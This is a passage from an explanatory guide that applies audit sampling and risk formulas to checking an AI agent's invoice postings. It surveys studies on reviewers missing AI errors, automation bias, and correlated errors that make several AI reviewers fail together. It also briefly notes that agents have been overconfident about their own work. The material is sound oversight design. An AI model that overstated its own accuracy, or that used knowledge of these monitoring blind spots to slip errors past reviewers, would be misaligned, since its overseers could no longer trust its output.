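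Unlike the audit formula, expected loss requires the reviewer to estimate the loss from each kind of error, and the ranking is unreliable if those estimates are wrong. It also sets no upper limit on the remaining risk. Lonkar therefore keeps separate limits for errors in critical details such as amounts and signs, so that good average results can't make up for them. A reviewer could similarly use the audit formula to set the minimum sample and expected loss to decide how to use any remaining time.

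### Letting AI scores guide a random sample

An AI model's risk scores can help a reviewer find more errors, but a reviewer who checks only the highest-scoring work learns little about the rest. Tax authorities have faced this choice for decades. Ijiri and Kaplan mention a New York branch of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that had stopped using random sampling because too many of the audits found nothing.

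In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS to test ways of choosing which tax returns to audit, using audit data from 2006 to 2014. Each method could choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, and then had to estimate the average underpayment across the full set.

| How the method chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Average bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found almost nothing |
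|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| At random, weighted by predicted risk | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The risk-weighted method gives every return a known chance of selection. To estimate the total, it divides each result by that chance, so an underpayment on a return with a 1% chance of selection counts for 100 similar returns. The method removed nearly all the bias and gave up only about 5% of the money.

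But the estimates varied much more. In a single year, the biased estimate would typically have been closer to the truth. Henderson and colleagues still consider the biased estimate unacceptable for many public agencies, because its bias doesn't average out over the years. A simpler compromise was to choose about 10% of the returns at random and the rest by predicted underpayment, which reduced the bias from 16.4% to 6.1%.

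*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for auditors. The auditor chooses an accuracy and a confidence level, such as an interval at most 5 percentage points wide with a 95% probability of containing the true share of total value that is misstated. The auditor then examines transactions one at a time, recalculates the interval after each, and stops when it is narrow enough.

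In this method, the auditor treats each possible share of misstated money as a hypothesis and places imaginary bets against it. Bets against a false hypothesis tend to make money. At 95% confidence, the auditor rules out a hypothesis once the bets against it have multiplied the starting stake by 20. For the true share, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever growing that much. Because this limit applies however long the audit runs, the auditor can stop at any time without weakening the 95% guarantee.

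The auditor can use AI scores in two ways. If the scores are known to be accurate within a certain range, the auditor can select each transaction with probability proportional to its value multiplied by its score. If their accuracy is unknown, the auditor selects by value alone and uses the scores to reduce the noise in the estimate. With this second method, poor scores save no time, but the guarantee still holds. In simulations with 200 transactions, scores that closely matched the true errors substantially reduced the number the auditor had to examine.

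Shekhar and colleagues tested the method, which covers overstatements of up to the full recorded amount, on simulated accounts and housing sales data. Its intervals were also wider than the invoice reviewer would want. An interval of 5% of the batch is $500,000 wide, more than three times performance materiality.

In prediction-powered inference, an AI estimates a value for every item, and people check a random sample to correct the AI's average error. Suppose an AI reviewer reads all 4,000 invoices and estimates that the ledger overstates costs by $90,000. A person checks a random sample and finds that the AI underestimates the overstatement by an average of $5 per invoice. The corrected estimate is $90,000 + 4,000 × $5, or $110,000. A better AI's errors vary less, so the reviewer needs fewer human checks for a given accuracy.

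The basic method gives every item the same chance of a human check. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), by Zrnic and Candès, instead directs more checks to items where the AI is uncertain. In their experiments, this could save over 80% of the checks that classical methods required. The saving depends on how well the AI's uncertainty predicts its mistakes. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) explains that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimate very noisy. Its method measures how good the scores are and moves the selection closer to equal chances when they are poor. Agents have been overconfident about their own work, so a reviewer should probably start near equal chances.

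Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, also choose which AI to use, dividing one budget between human checks and several AI models that differ in price and accuracy. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) presents a method that spreads human work over many questions while estimating how good the AI is on each. In its simulations of 100 questions, methods that ignored the AI had errors 75% to 128% above those of an ideal policy.

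These methods are better suited to estimating a total than to confirming that rare errors are absent. The usual confidence interval depends on how much the results vary within the sample. If the AI and the person agree on every sampled invoice, there is no variation, and the interval can shrink to almost nothing even though the unsampled invoices may contain errors. The zero-error formula for monetary-unit sampling avoids this problem because it is based on the chance that a clean sample misses a material error.

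For claims and other work without a dollar value, *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) offers a method in which experts check the items an AI is least certain about and the AI's answers are kept for the rest. The method sends the experts enough items that, with high probability, no more than a chosen share of the finished set is wrong. It counts all mistakes of the same kind equally, so a reviewer would still need to examine critical claims separately.

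For the invoice batch, the reviewer can get much of the benefit without new software by selecting 93 dollars at random, then spending any remaining time on the invoices with the highest AI scores. The reviewer should correct the errors found in both sets but record them separately, because only the random selections support a conclusion about the unexamined invoices.

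## Allowing for errors the reviewer fails to notice

The sample of 93 is large enough only if the reviewer recognises every error in the selected invoices. In a footnote to the appendix containing the formula, the PCAOB assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible, given the quality controls in effect. But it also warns in the same standard that an auditor can test every transaction and still miss a material error, sometimes because the procedure can't reveal it. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts a company has recorded won't uncover any it never recorded.

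The PCAOB's assumption is more plausible for an audit firm, where senior staff plan and supervise the work, than for one person checking an agent's output. Sometimes nobody checks the output. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 code changes submitted by AI agents. About 61% had no recorded review, and people visibly took part in only 16%. Someone may have read the others without leaving a comment, but a team can't assume that.

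### How many errors people find

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, had an AI research agent's work written up as a paper and planted errors that misrepresented the code or the logs. They gave eight people an hour each to find the errors. The four who had only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four could also question an AI "audit agent" with access to the complete research record, and they found an average of 3.5 each.

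People with the audit agent reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched a planted error, while people without it reported 21, of which only 1 matched. The groups were tiny, and an hour is very little time to understand a research codebase. Some of the reported problems that matched no planted error may have been real flaws in the paper. Still, nonsampling risk was far from negligible in the group without the agent.

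People also miss errors that need no technical skill to spot. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to look for flaws in eight AI analyses of a television company's sales. Every task carried a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus. The group didn't consistently detect any flaw, and all ten people missed some that could have led to bad decisions. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and five of the ten people noticed.

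Dividing the explanation into separate steps helped people notice that flaw. In a second survey, eight of nine people noticed it with this layout, but only four of nine did when the researchers added alternative methods to each step. The AI model was Llama 3.1, which is now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes aren't necessarily easier to see.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested how people judge the finished work of a web-browsing agent. Twelve employees of a large technology company saw the agent's answers with one of three summaries and decided whether each answer was correct.

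| Summary shown with the answer | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each summary came with different questions, which could explain some of the gap between the summaries. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked reasonable. In a final study with 12 participants, an improved display helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the older display.

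Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone checking a dictated note may have a recording or remember what was said. An invoice reviewer also has something to compare the work with, so 70% recognition is a reasonable figure to try in the formula. But none of these experiments measured recognition of errors in invoices.

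Poor review doesn't necessarily leave more undetected errors in AI work than in human work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked at what programmers at one company did after their code changes were accepted. They submitted a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often if the original change was labelled as AI-written. But they also submitted a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they may just have been busier. The paper calls this evidence suggestive. It also only compares AI-written code with other code, whose reviewers miss errors too.

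Omissions are particularly hard to notice. None of Virk and Liu's first ten participants pointed out variables that the AI should have added to its sales analysis. *For the record* warns that reviewers of clinical notes may also struggle to see what is absent. A reviewer of the invoice batch could easily overlook a missing early-payment discount, even after noticing a $2,500 invoice posted as $25,000. The reviewer can list what each posting should contain before opening the ledger, then check for each item.

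### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. People may overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or follow wrong advice. In the invoice batch, a reviewer might skim an invoice because an AI reviewer has approved it, or read a training bill correctly but still accept the agent's decision to post it as IT.

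Experts also follow wrong advice from AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgment about whether the share was above 25% because the AI was wrong. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must be higher than 7%. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

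Giving reviewers more time may not be enough to stop them missing errors. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, software engineers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced radiologists' fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A reviewer who has watched an agent post ten good batches is in a similar position to those radiologists after the first ten images.

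Other experiments are less discouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. An accountant who is accountable for the budget may therefore do better than most participants in these experiments.

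Skilled people still let errors through. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people about AI-assisted programming, 99.1% said they had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Only a quarter said they thoroughly read every line before running it. More experienced respondents reported reading more carefully, but the correlation was modest (0.27).

Explanations can make automation bias worse. Beginners who made charts with ChatGPT in *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) trusted charts that looked clear, even ones with design flaws they hadn't recognised. The researchers found only three attempts to verify the data. In an experiment with 90 people, *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found that participants tended to see an AI's statements about data as more accurate when the statements came with citations. But *Enhancing Understanding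 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources.

Some of this disagreement may come from how easy the explanations were to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five earlier studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out independently. A link to the contract clause on delivery charges would meet that condition, but a fluent paragraph about why the agent added the charge would still leave the reviewer to find the contract.

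### Answering before seeing the agent's answer

Cognitive forcing is a way to interrupt automatic acceptance, often by making people give their own answer before they see the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog*, it has reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. But three versions of it failed in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

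People can also give an independent answer and then abandon it. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants guessed an answer, then talked to a language model and tended to move toward its answer. They moved less when the model was wrong, which suggests they weren't just deferring to it. Participants who also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate than the others when the model's own guess was wrong, but no more accurate overall.

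The FRC suggests that auditors may form an independent view and compare some or all of an AI tool's output with it. For instance, an auditor could list the risks without using the tool, then compare that list with the tool's. The FRC also wants reviewers to be competent to recognise deficiencies in the output, which may require a specialist.

An independent check is easy to arrange for invoices. The reviewer sees the original document but not the agent's posting, and records the supplier, amount and category. Software then lists the differences. Because the posting is hidden, the reviewer has to read each invoice and can't just skim the agent's answer and approve it. When the two answers differ, the reviewer should look up the relevant rule before changing either one. Otherwise, the reviewer might accept the agent's answer because it sounds more certain.

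An independent answer doesn't help if the reviewer shares the agent's misunderstanding. A reviewer who also thinks delivery is extra will approve the false $40 delivery charge every time, while one who knows the suppliers' terms will spot it on the first invoice.

### Two kinds of 70% recognition

Suppose the reviewer recognises each error independently 70% of the time. The chance that a selected dollar leads the reviewer to recognise a false invoice then falls from 1.5% to 1.05%, and the sample for a detection risk of 25% becomes:

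n = 1.386 ÷ (0.015 × 0.70) = 132.03, rounded up to 133

Reviewing the 40 extra selections takes about three hours. If the reviewer checks only 93, detection risk is about 38%, and audit risk is 7.5% instead of 5%.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the reviewer can't recognise this kind of error at all, and otherwise the reviewer recognises it every time. Average recognition is still 70%, but detection risk becomes:

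0.30 + 0.70 × e^(−0.015n)

With 93 selections, detection risk is about 47%. A larger sample reduces only the second term, so detection risk never falls below 30%. The allowed level is 25%, so no sample is large enough. Even if the reviewer examined all 4,000 invoices, audit risk would be 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.30, or 6%.

The required sample grows quickly as the chance of such a blind spot approaches 25%.

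| Chance that the reviewer can't recognise the error | Selections needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 93 |
| 10% | 120 |
| 20% | 185 |
| 24% | 289 |
| 30% | No sample is large enough |

The blind-spot calculation probably suits agent work better when one misunderstanding causes most of the errors. A reviewer who misses an error through inattention could catch it on the next affected invoice, but seeing it again doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't know the rule.

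A colleague can find out which calculation applies by planting errors in copies of old invoices and mixing the copies into the reviewer's work. Suppose the colleague plants five duplicates, five wrong amounts, five wrong categories and five false delivery charges, and the reviewer finds 14 of the 20. If the six misses are spread across all four types, 133 is a reasonable but rough estimate of the sample size needed. The 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 20 is about 46% to 88%, which corresponds to sample sizes of roughly 200 down to 105. If the reviewer misses all five false delivery charges, a larger sample won't help the reviewer catch errors of that type.

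The colleague shouldn't announce which invoices are part of the test, because people who expect planted errors may look harder than usual. Even so, the test can't reveal a blind spot that the colleague and the reviewer share.

If a reviewer repeatedly misses a type of error, catching it requires a different procedure or a different reviewer. Comparing the ledger with suppliers' statements would reveal the delivery charges, even to a reviewer who didn't know the delivery terms, because each supplier's total would be lower than the ledger's. Someone from purchasing who negotiated those terms might notice the charges immediately. A duplicate posting can look correct beside its invoice, so the reviewer needs to search the ledger for repeated invoice numbers.

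### Having AI examine every invoice

A company could have an AI reviewer read all 4,000 invoices. This removes sampling risk but not nonsampling risk. If there is a 30% chance that the AI can't recognise the kind of error in the batch, detection risk is at least 30%, and the company can't reduce it by adding more invoices. The FRC warns that AI evidence on each item may be less conclusive. This matters because a weak check of every invoice can leave more risk than a strong check of 93.

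Checking every item is most useful for errors that show up only when someone compares items with each other. A sample of 93 is unlikely to include both copies of an ordinary invoice, but software can search the whole ledger without AI and will find both if they have the same number.

AI reviewers can have blind spots too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Individual AI systems caught between 30 and 71 of them, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. Adding more AI reviewers may therefore not help catch omissions, which people also find hardest to see.

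An AI reviewer also needs the right evidence. Queen and colleagues tested AI auditors on research claims, half of which they had altered to exaggerate the results. They measured performance with F1, a score that falls from a maximum of 1 as auditors miss errors or raise false alarms. The best auditor scored 0.965 with the full research record but only 0.268 with the report alone. In the invoice batch, an AI that sees the ledger but not the original documents might similarly judge only whether the postings look plausible.

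Reviewers can be wrong too, so their answers aren't always the right standard for judging the AI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a comparison in which an AI agent's answers matched a human audit on 86% of 340 statistical claims. A third check of the disagreements found errors in both the agent's work and the audit. If the reviewer and the AI disagree about an invoice, the reviewer should check the document or ask the supplier before deciding who is right.

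Full examination can also take more human time than sampling. If the AI wrongly flags 3% of the invoices, the reviewer has 120 false alarms to clear, which takes ten hours at five minutes each. The random sample of 93 takes about seven hours. A company that uses both should include invoices the AI has approved in the random sample, and hide the AI's verdict until the reviewer has recorded an answer. The reviewer can then find some of the errors the AI missed, and is less tempted to accept its approval.

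## When multiplying the risks understates the danger

Multiplying inherent risk, control risk and detection risk gives the right audit risk only if each figure accounts for the earlier failures. Control risk must be the chance that the checks miss an error in batches that contain one. Detection risk must be the chance that the reviewer misses an error that the checks missed. Work that is hard for an agent to do correctly is often hard to check too, so multiplying figures that were measured separately can give a risk that is much too low.

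### Easy and hard batches

Written out in full, the formula is:

P(error gets through) = P(error) × P(checks miss it | error) × P(reviewer misses it | error that the checks missed)

The vertical bar means "given". This equation always holds, but the reviewer can ignore the conditions and measure each risk separately only if the failures are unrelated. The appendix to the PCAOB's sampling standard is inconsistent on this point. It defines the risk for detailed tests as the chance of missing an error "given that" the controls and other tests missed it, but later calls the risks "independent".

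Suppose half of a company's batches are easy for both the agent and the checks, and half are hard for both.

| | Easy batches | Hard batches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Control risk | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Still materially wrong after the checks | 1% | 63% | 32% |

Multiplying the average inherent risk by the average control risk gives 20%, the same as for the invoice batch. But 32% of the batches are still wrong after the checks, so a detection risk of 25% leaves an audit risk of 8%, not 5%.

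The control risk of 50% is too low. Among 100 easy and 100 hard batches, the agent gets 10 easy and 70 hard ones materially wrong. The checks miss 1 of the 10 and 63 of the 70, or 64 of the 80 in total, so the correct control risk is 80%. This lowers the acceptable detection risk to 15.6% and raises the sample from 93 to 124.

A reviewer could get 50% by planting equal numbers of errors in copies of easy and hard batches, even though the agent makes most of its errors in the hard ones. The finance team's 50% for the invoice batch avoids this problem because it comes from the eight batches the agent actually got wrong.

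The reviewer may also miss more errors in hard batches. If detection risk is 10% on easy batches and 40% on hard ones, the average is still 25%, but audit risk rises to 12.7%.

The work can also be safer than the formula suggests when the agent's failures and the checks' failures are related. If the team uses its best checks on the hard batches, so control risk is 90% on easy batches and 10% on hard ones, only 8% of batches are still wrong after the checks. A detection risk of 25% then leaves an audit risk of 2%. Multiplying the averages is therefore dangerous mainly when the checks are weakest on the batches the agent is most likely to get wrong.

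### Nine models and two effective votes

The same problem arises when a company adds a second AI reviewer. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 4%. For related misses, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With a correlation of 0.39, the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.39 × 0.16, or about 10%. The added reviewer misses a fifth of all errors, but about half of those that got past the existing reviewer.

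In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI models from seven companies. Each model read 1,000 pairs of short statements and decided whether one statement implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority's answer as correct.

To express the result as a number of independent votes, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling:

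effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

For nine models with an average correlation of 0.391, the effective number is 9 ÷ 4.13, or 2.18. It would be nine if the errors were unrelated and one if the models always erred together. As the number of models grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here, so a company could add any number of similar models without getting the equivalent of three independent ones.

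All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, less than one such case would have been expected. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli calculated that the vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had the same individual error patterns but erred independently. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, so unanimous approval from nine AI reviewers could be weaker evidence than it seems.

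Changing the wording of the question hardly affected the effective number, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Models from the same company shared only slightly more errors than models from different companies, and each of the three most closely correlated pairs was made up of models from different companies.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous statements, but the effective number was still only 2.67 on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. It was 1.99 on another test, in which the models had to pick the better of two AI responses and the right choice was known.

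The effective number describes how much adding voters improves a vote, so putting it into the audit risk formula would be a mistake. The nine models had an average error rate of 32.5%. If they behaved like 2.18 independent models, all of them would be wrong on about 86 of the 1,000 pairs (0.325 to the power of 2.18), but the actual number was 51. A reviewer who wants to know how often every check fails has to count those cases directly.

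### Other evidence that models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. In one of its datasets, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. So although better models make fewer mistakes, those that remain may be harder for another good model to catch.

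Suppose an AI reviewer chooses its own category for each invoice and approves the agent's posting if the two categories match. If both are wrong on 100 invoices and agree as often as the models in that dataset, the reviewer approves 60 of the wrong postings.

An AI grader can also distort the estimate of inherent risk. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models by marking mistakes they shared as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger models by marking some right answers as wrong. So a finance team that has an AI count the errors in its 20 earlier batches should check a sample of the AI's verdicts, using invoices whose correct postings the team knows.

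*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between three models' errors in forecasting 568 real events. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. But Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 1 or 0, from the forecast, so a surprising event gives every forecaster a large error in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently. The 0.77 figure therefore probably exaggerates how much the models share mistaken beliefs.

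Using models from different families may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on true and false claims from five datasets. They used the models' answers and also trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher for mixed pairs (8.9%) than for same-family pairs (8.4%).

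The gain is so small because lowering the correlation doesn't change the p₁p₂ term in the joint miss formula, which made up about half of the shared errors. A company choosing a second AI reviewer should probably care more about the reviewer's accuracy than about who developed it.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that two models share errors without knowing the right answers. They give each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they must share an error, so their rate of shared errors is at least the fraction of claim pairs where this happens.

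On three of the datasets, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, between 8% and 37% of the pairs on which two models agreed hid a shared error. Contradictions alone proved an error in at least 2% to 11% of those pairs. The method can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. In the invoice batch, it would expose an AI reviewer that agrees both that a supplier's prices include delivery and that they don't, but not one that consistently answers that delivery is extra.

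The researchers then trained a detector to find the shared errors among claims that both models had accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on datasets it had trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones. Using both models' activations worked no better than using only the better model's. A finance team would therefore need examples of its own past errors to train such a detector, and might do just as well by training a better checker.

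### From short questions to agent work

Kohli warns that correlations between models' errors may differ for open-ended work and code review. A model that chooses between three answers has only two ways to be wrong, so it can easily make the same mistake as another model. An agent's work can go wrong in many more ways, and a reviewer with tools can look up a contract instead of relying on what it learned in training. Many of the models in these experiments are also more than a year old.

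Litvak's test of AI peer review is more encouraging. The best single system missed 29 of the 100 planted errors, but all the systems together missed only seven, so the others must have caught many of the errors that the best one missed.

Gorbett and colleagues had two models judge the same fixed claims, but they think errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another wrote. Choosing a category for an invoice is similar to answering a multiple-choice question, so the results probably apply better to wrong categories than to invoices the agent never posted.

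A correlation of 0.39 is therefore a reasonable value to try until the company has its own figures. Suppose the finance team adds an AI reviewer that would miss half of the materially wrong batches, as the existing checks do. If the misses were unrelated, control risk would fall from 50% to 25%, and the sample would shrink from 93 to 47. At a correlation of 0.39, control risk falls only to about 35%, and the team needs a sample of 69. If the team assumes independence and stops at 47, the audit risk is 6.9%.

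### What random selection protects

A random sample gives some protection against these shared blind spots. Neither the agent nor the checks influence which dollars the reviewer selects, so an error that both missed is as likely to be in the sample as an equally large obvious one. A reviewer who selects invoices by AI risk score loses this protection, because the AI may give low scores to the same errors the automated checks missed.

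But random selection doesn't help the reviewer recognise an error. The PCAOB notes that evaluating a sample, strictly speaking, concerns only whether the sample contains a proportionate share of the errors, not how the auditor treats the items.

The errors that automated checks leave for the reviewer are also harder to recognise than the agent's original errors. Suppose half of the agent's errors by value are obvious and half are subtle. The reviewer recognises 90% of the obvious ones and 40% of the subtle ones, or 65% on average. The automated checks remove 90% of the obvious errors but only 20% of the subtle ones.

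Out of $200,000 of errors, $10,000 of obvious ones and $80,000 of subtle ones remain after the automated checks. The reviewer would recognise $9,000 of the obvious errors and $32,000 of the subtle ones, which is 46% of what is left. If the reviewer recognises each error independently, a detection risk of 25% requires 143 selections at 65% recognition and 203 at 46%. A colleague who tests the reviewer with planted errors should therefore run the automated checks on them first and use only the errors that get through.

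### How auditors have dealt with dependence

Accounting researchers noticed the problem soon after the formula appeared. In 1983, Cushing and Loebbecke argued that inherent risk and both parts of detection risk depend on a company's controls, a critique Prinsloo (2008) describes in detail in *The Development and Evaluation of Risk-Based Audit Approaches*. Weak controls make it less useful to compare this year's figures with last year's, because last year's may be wrong or someone may have adjusted this year's to look normal. Buckless (1989), in *Modeling External Auditors' Evaluations of Audit Risk*, repeats another of their examples, in which weak controls make employees more tempted to commit fraud because they are less likely to get caught, so inherent risk and control risk rise together.

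Standard setters responded by defining inherent risk as the risk that would exist without related controls. That separates it from control risk in theory, but auditors have rarely seen a company operate without its controls.

In *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, Kinney (1984) compared estimating inherent risk on its own to asking a security worker at Kansas City's airport how many passengers would carry guns if there were no controls. The worker might be able to estimate the chance that a departing plane has a gun on board, but has never seen the airport without controls, and passengers behave differently because they expect a search. Kinney therefore preferred to estimate inherent and control risk together, as the chance that an error occurs and gets past the controls.

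Unlike the airport worker, a reviewer of agent work can switch off the checks in a test ledger and see what the agent does. But if the agent normally corrects its work in response to the checks' error messages, it may behave differently without them, and the result would then be misleading.

Researchers have also tested whether auditors take the dependence into account. In *The Audit Risk Model*, Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler (2000) asked experienced auditors to assess each risk in turn and tested whether the earlier assessments helped predict the later ones. According to Prinsloo, they helped substantially, and the researchers suggested changing the formula to allow for dependent risks. In a related experiment, Messier and Austen found that auditors who rated inherent risk higher also tended to rate control risk higher.

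Real audit files gave a different result. Prinsloo describes a 1993 study in which Waller found no significant association between the two ratings. But the auditors had set control risk at the maximum in most cases, so it varied little and any association would have been hard to detect.

Based on the experimental evidence, Dusenbury and colleagues thought auditors seemed capable of assessing the risks in combination, so auditors need not automatically set inherent risk at the maximum as a precaution. The experiments support this only in part, because they show that auditors adjust one rating in light of another but don't show that they adjust it by the right amount.

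### The risk in accepted work

Even with correct conditional figures, the formula gives only the share of all batches that are both wrong and accepted. A finance director who has just received an accepted batch needs a different figure, the chance that this batch is wrong.

Of 100 batches like the invoice batch, 20 are materially wrong after the automated checks and 80 are sound. With a detection risk of 25%, the reviewer catches 15 of the 20 and accepts the other five, along with the 80 sound ones. Of the 85 accepted batches, five (5.9%) are materially wrong.

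In general, if r is the chance that a batch is still wrong after the checks:

risk in accepted work = (r × DR) ÷ (r × DR + 1 − r)

The difference from the usual formula grows quickly with r. In each row below, the usual formula gives an audit risk of 5%.

| Chance the batch is wrong before the review | Detection risk | Sample | Risk in accepted work | Sample needed to lower that to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
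| 20% | 25% | 93 | 5.9% | 104 |
| 50% | 10% | 154 | 9.1% | 197 |
| 80% | 6.25% | 185 | 20% | 289 |
| 100% | 5% | 200 | 100% | No sample is large enough |

The last row is an extreme case in which the reviewer knows that the batch is wrong, so a clean sample can only mean that the sample missed the error.

This is called the Bayesian objection to the audit risk model, after Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Leslie made it in detail in 1984, using a formula that a Canadian study group had recommended in 1980. *Audit Risk Modelling* (Woodhead, 1992) describes multiplication as the US and UK approach and the Bayesian model as the Canadian one.

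In one of Leslie's examples, inherent risk is 75%, the controls miss 30% of errors, the broad comparisons miss 40% and the detailed tests miss 25%. Multiplying the four percentages gives a risk of 2.25%, but the risk of error in accepted accounts is 8.3%. To reduce that risk to 3%, the auditor would need a sample more than twice as large as the usual formula requires for a 3% target.

Kinney agreed with the objection but corrected the calculation. Leslie had left out the accounts in which the controls caught an error, although these could be correct by the time the auditor saw them. The 5.9% for the invoice batch includes such cases, and without them it would be 7.7%.

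Kinney also pointed out that auditors sometimes reject sound accounts. If the invoice reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of the sound batches, only 72 sound batches are accepted, and the five wrong ones make up 6.5% of all accepted batches. Johnstone (1994), in *Audit risk in terms of probabilities*, made the more general point that an auditor needs to know the rates of both false acceptance and false rejection to interpret a test result. If the reviewer looks again at every rejected batch and eventually accepts the sound ones, the figure returns to 5.9%.

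In *The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence*, Derks, de Swart and colleagues (2025) measure the strength of audit evidence with the Bayes factor, which compares how likely a result is under two competing explanations. In the invoice batch, a clean sample is certain if the batch contains no errors and has a 25% chance if the batch is materially wrong, so the Bayes factor is 4. Before the sample, the odds that the batch was sound were 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. A clean sample multiplies those odds by 4, giving 16 to 1, which is again a 5.9% chance that the batch is wrong.

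### When there is no evidence either way

Setting a risk at 100% for lack of evidence is cautious in the usual formula because it leads to the largest sample. In the Bayesian formula, the same setting means the reviewer is certain the batch is wrong, which isn't what the reviewer believes.

Srivastava and Shafer (1992) proposed measuring audit risk with belief functions. Unlike an ordinary probability, which has to divide 100% between "sound" and "materially wrong", a belief function can leave part of the 100% uncommitted to express a lack of evidence. The plausibility of a material error is the part committed to "materially wrong" plus the uncommitted part.

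A reviewer with no evidence leaves 100% of their belief uncommitted. The plausibility of an error is then 100%, although the reviewer has no belief in one. If a clean sample supports "sound" at 95%, 5% remains uncommitted, and the plausibility of an error falls to 5%. When several pieces of evidence all support "sound", combining them means multiplying their uncommitted parts, which produces a formula much like the auditors'.

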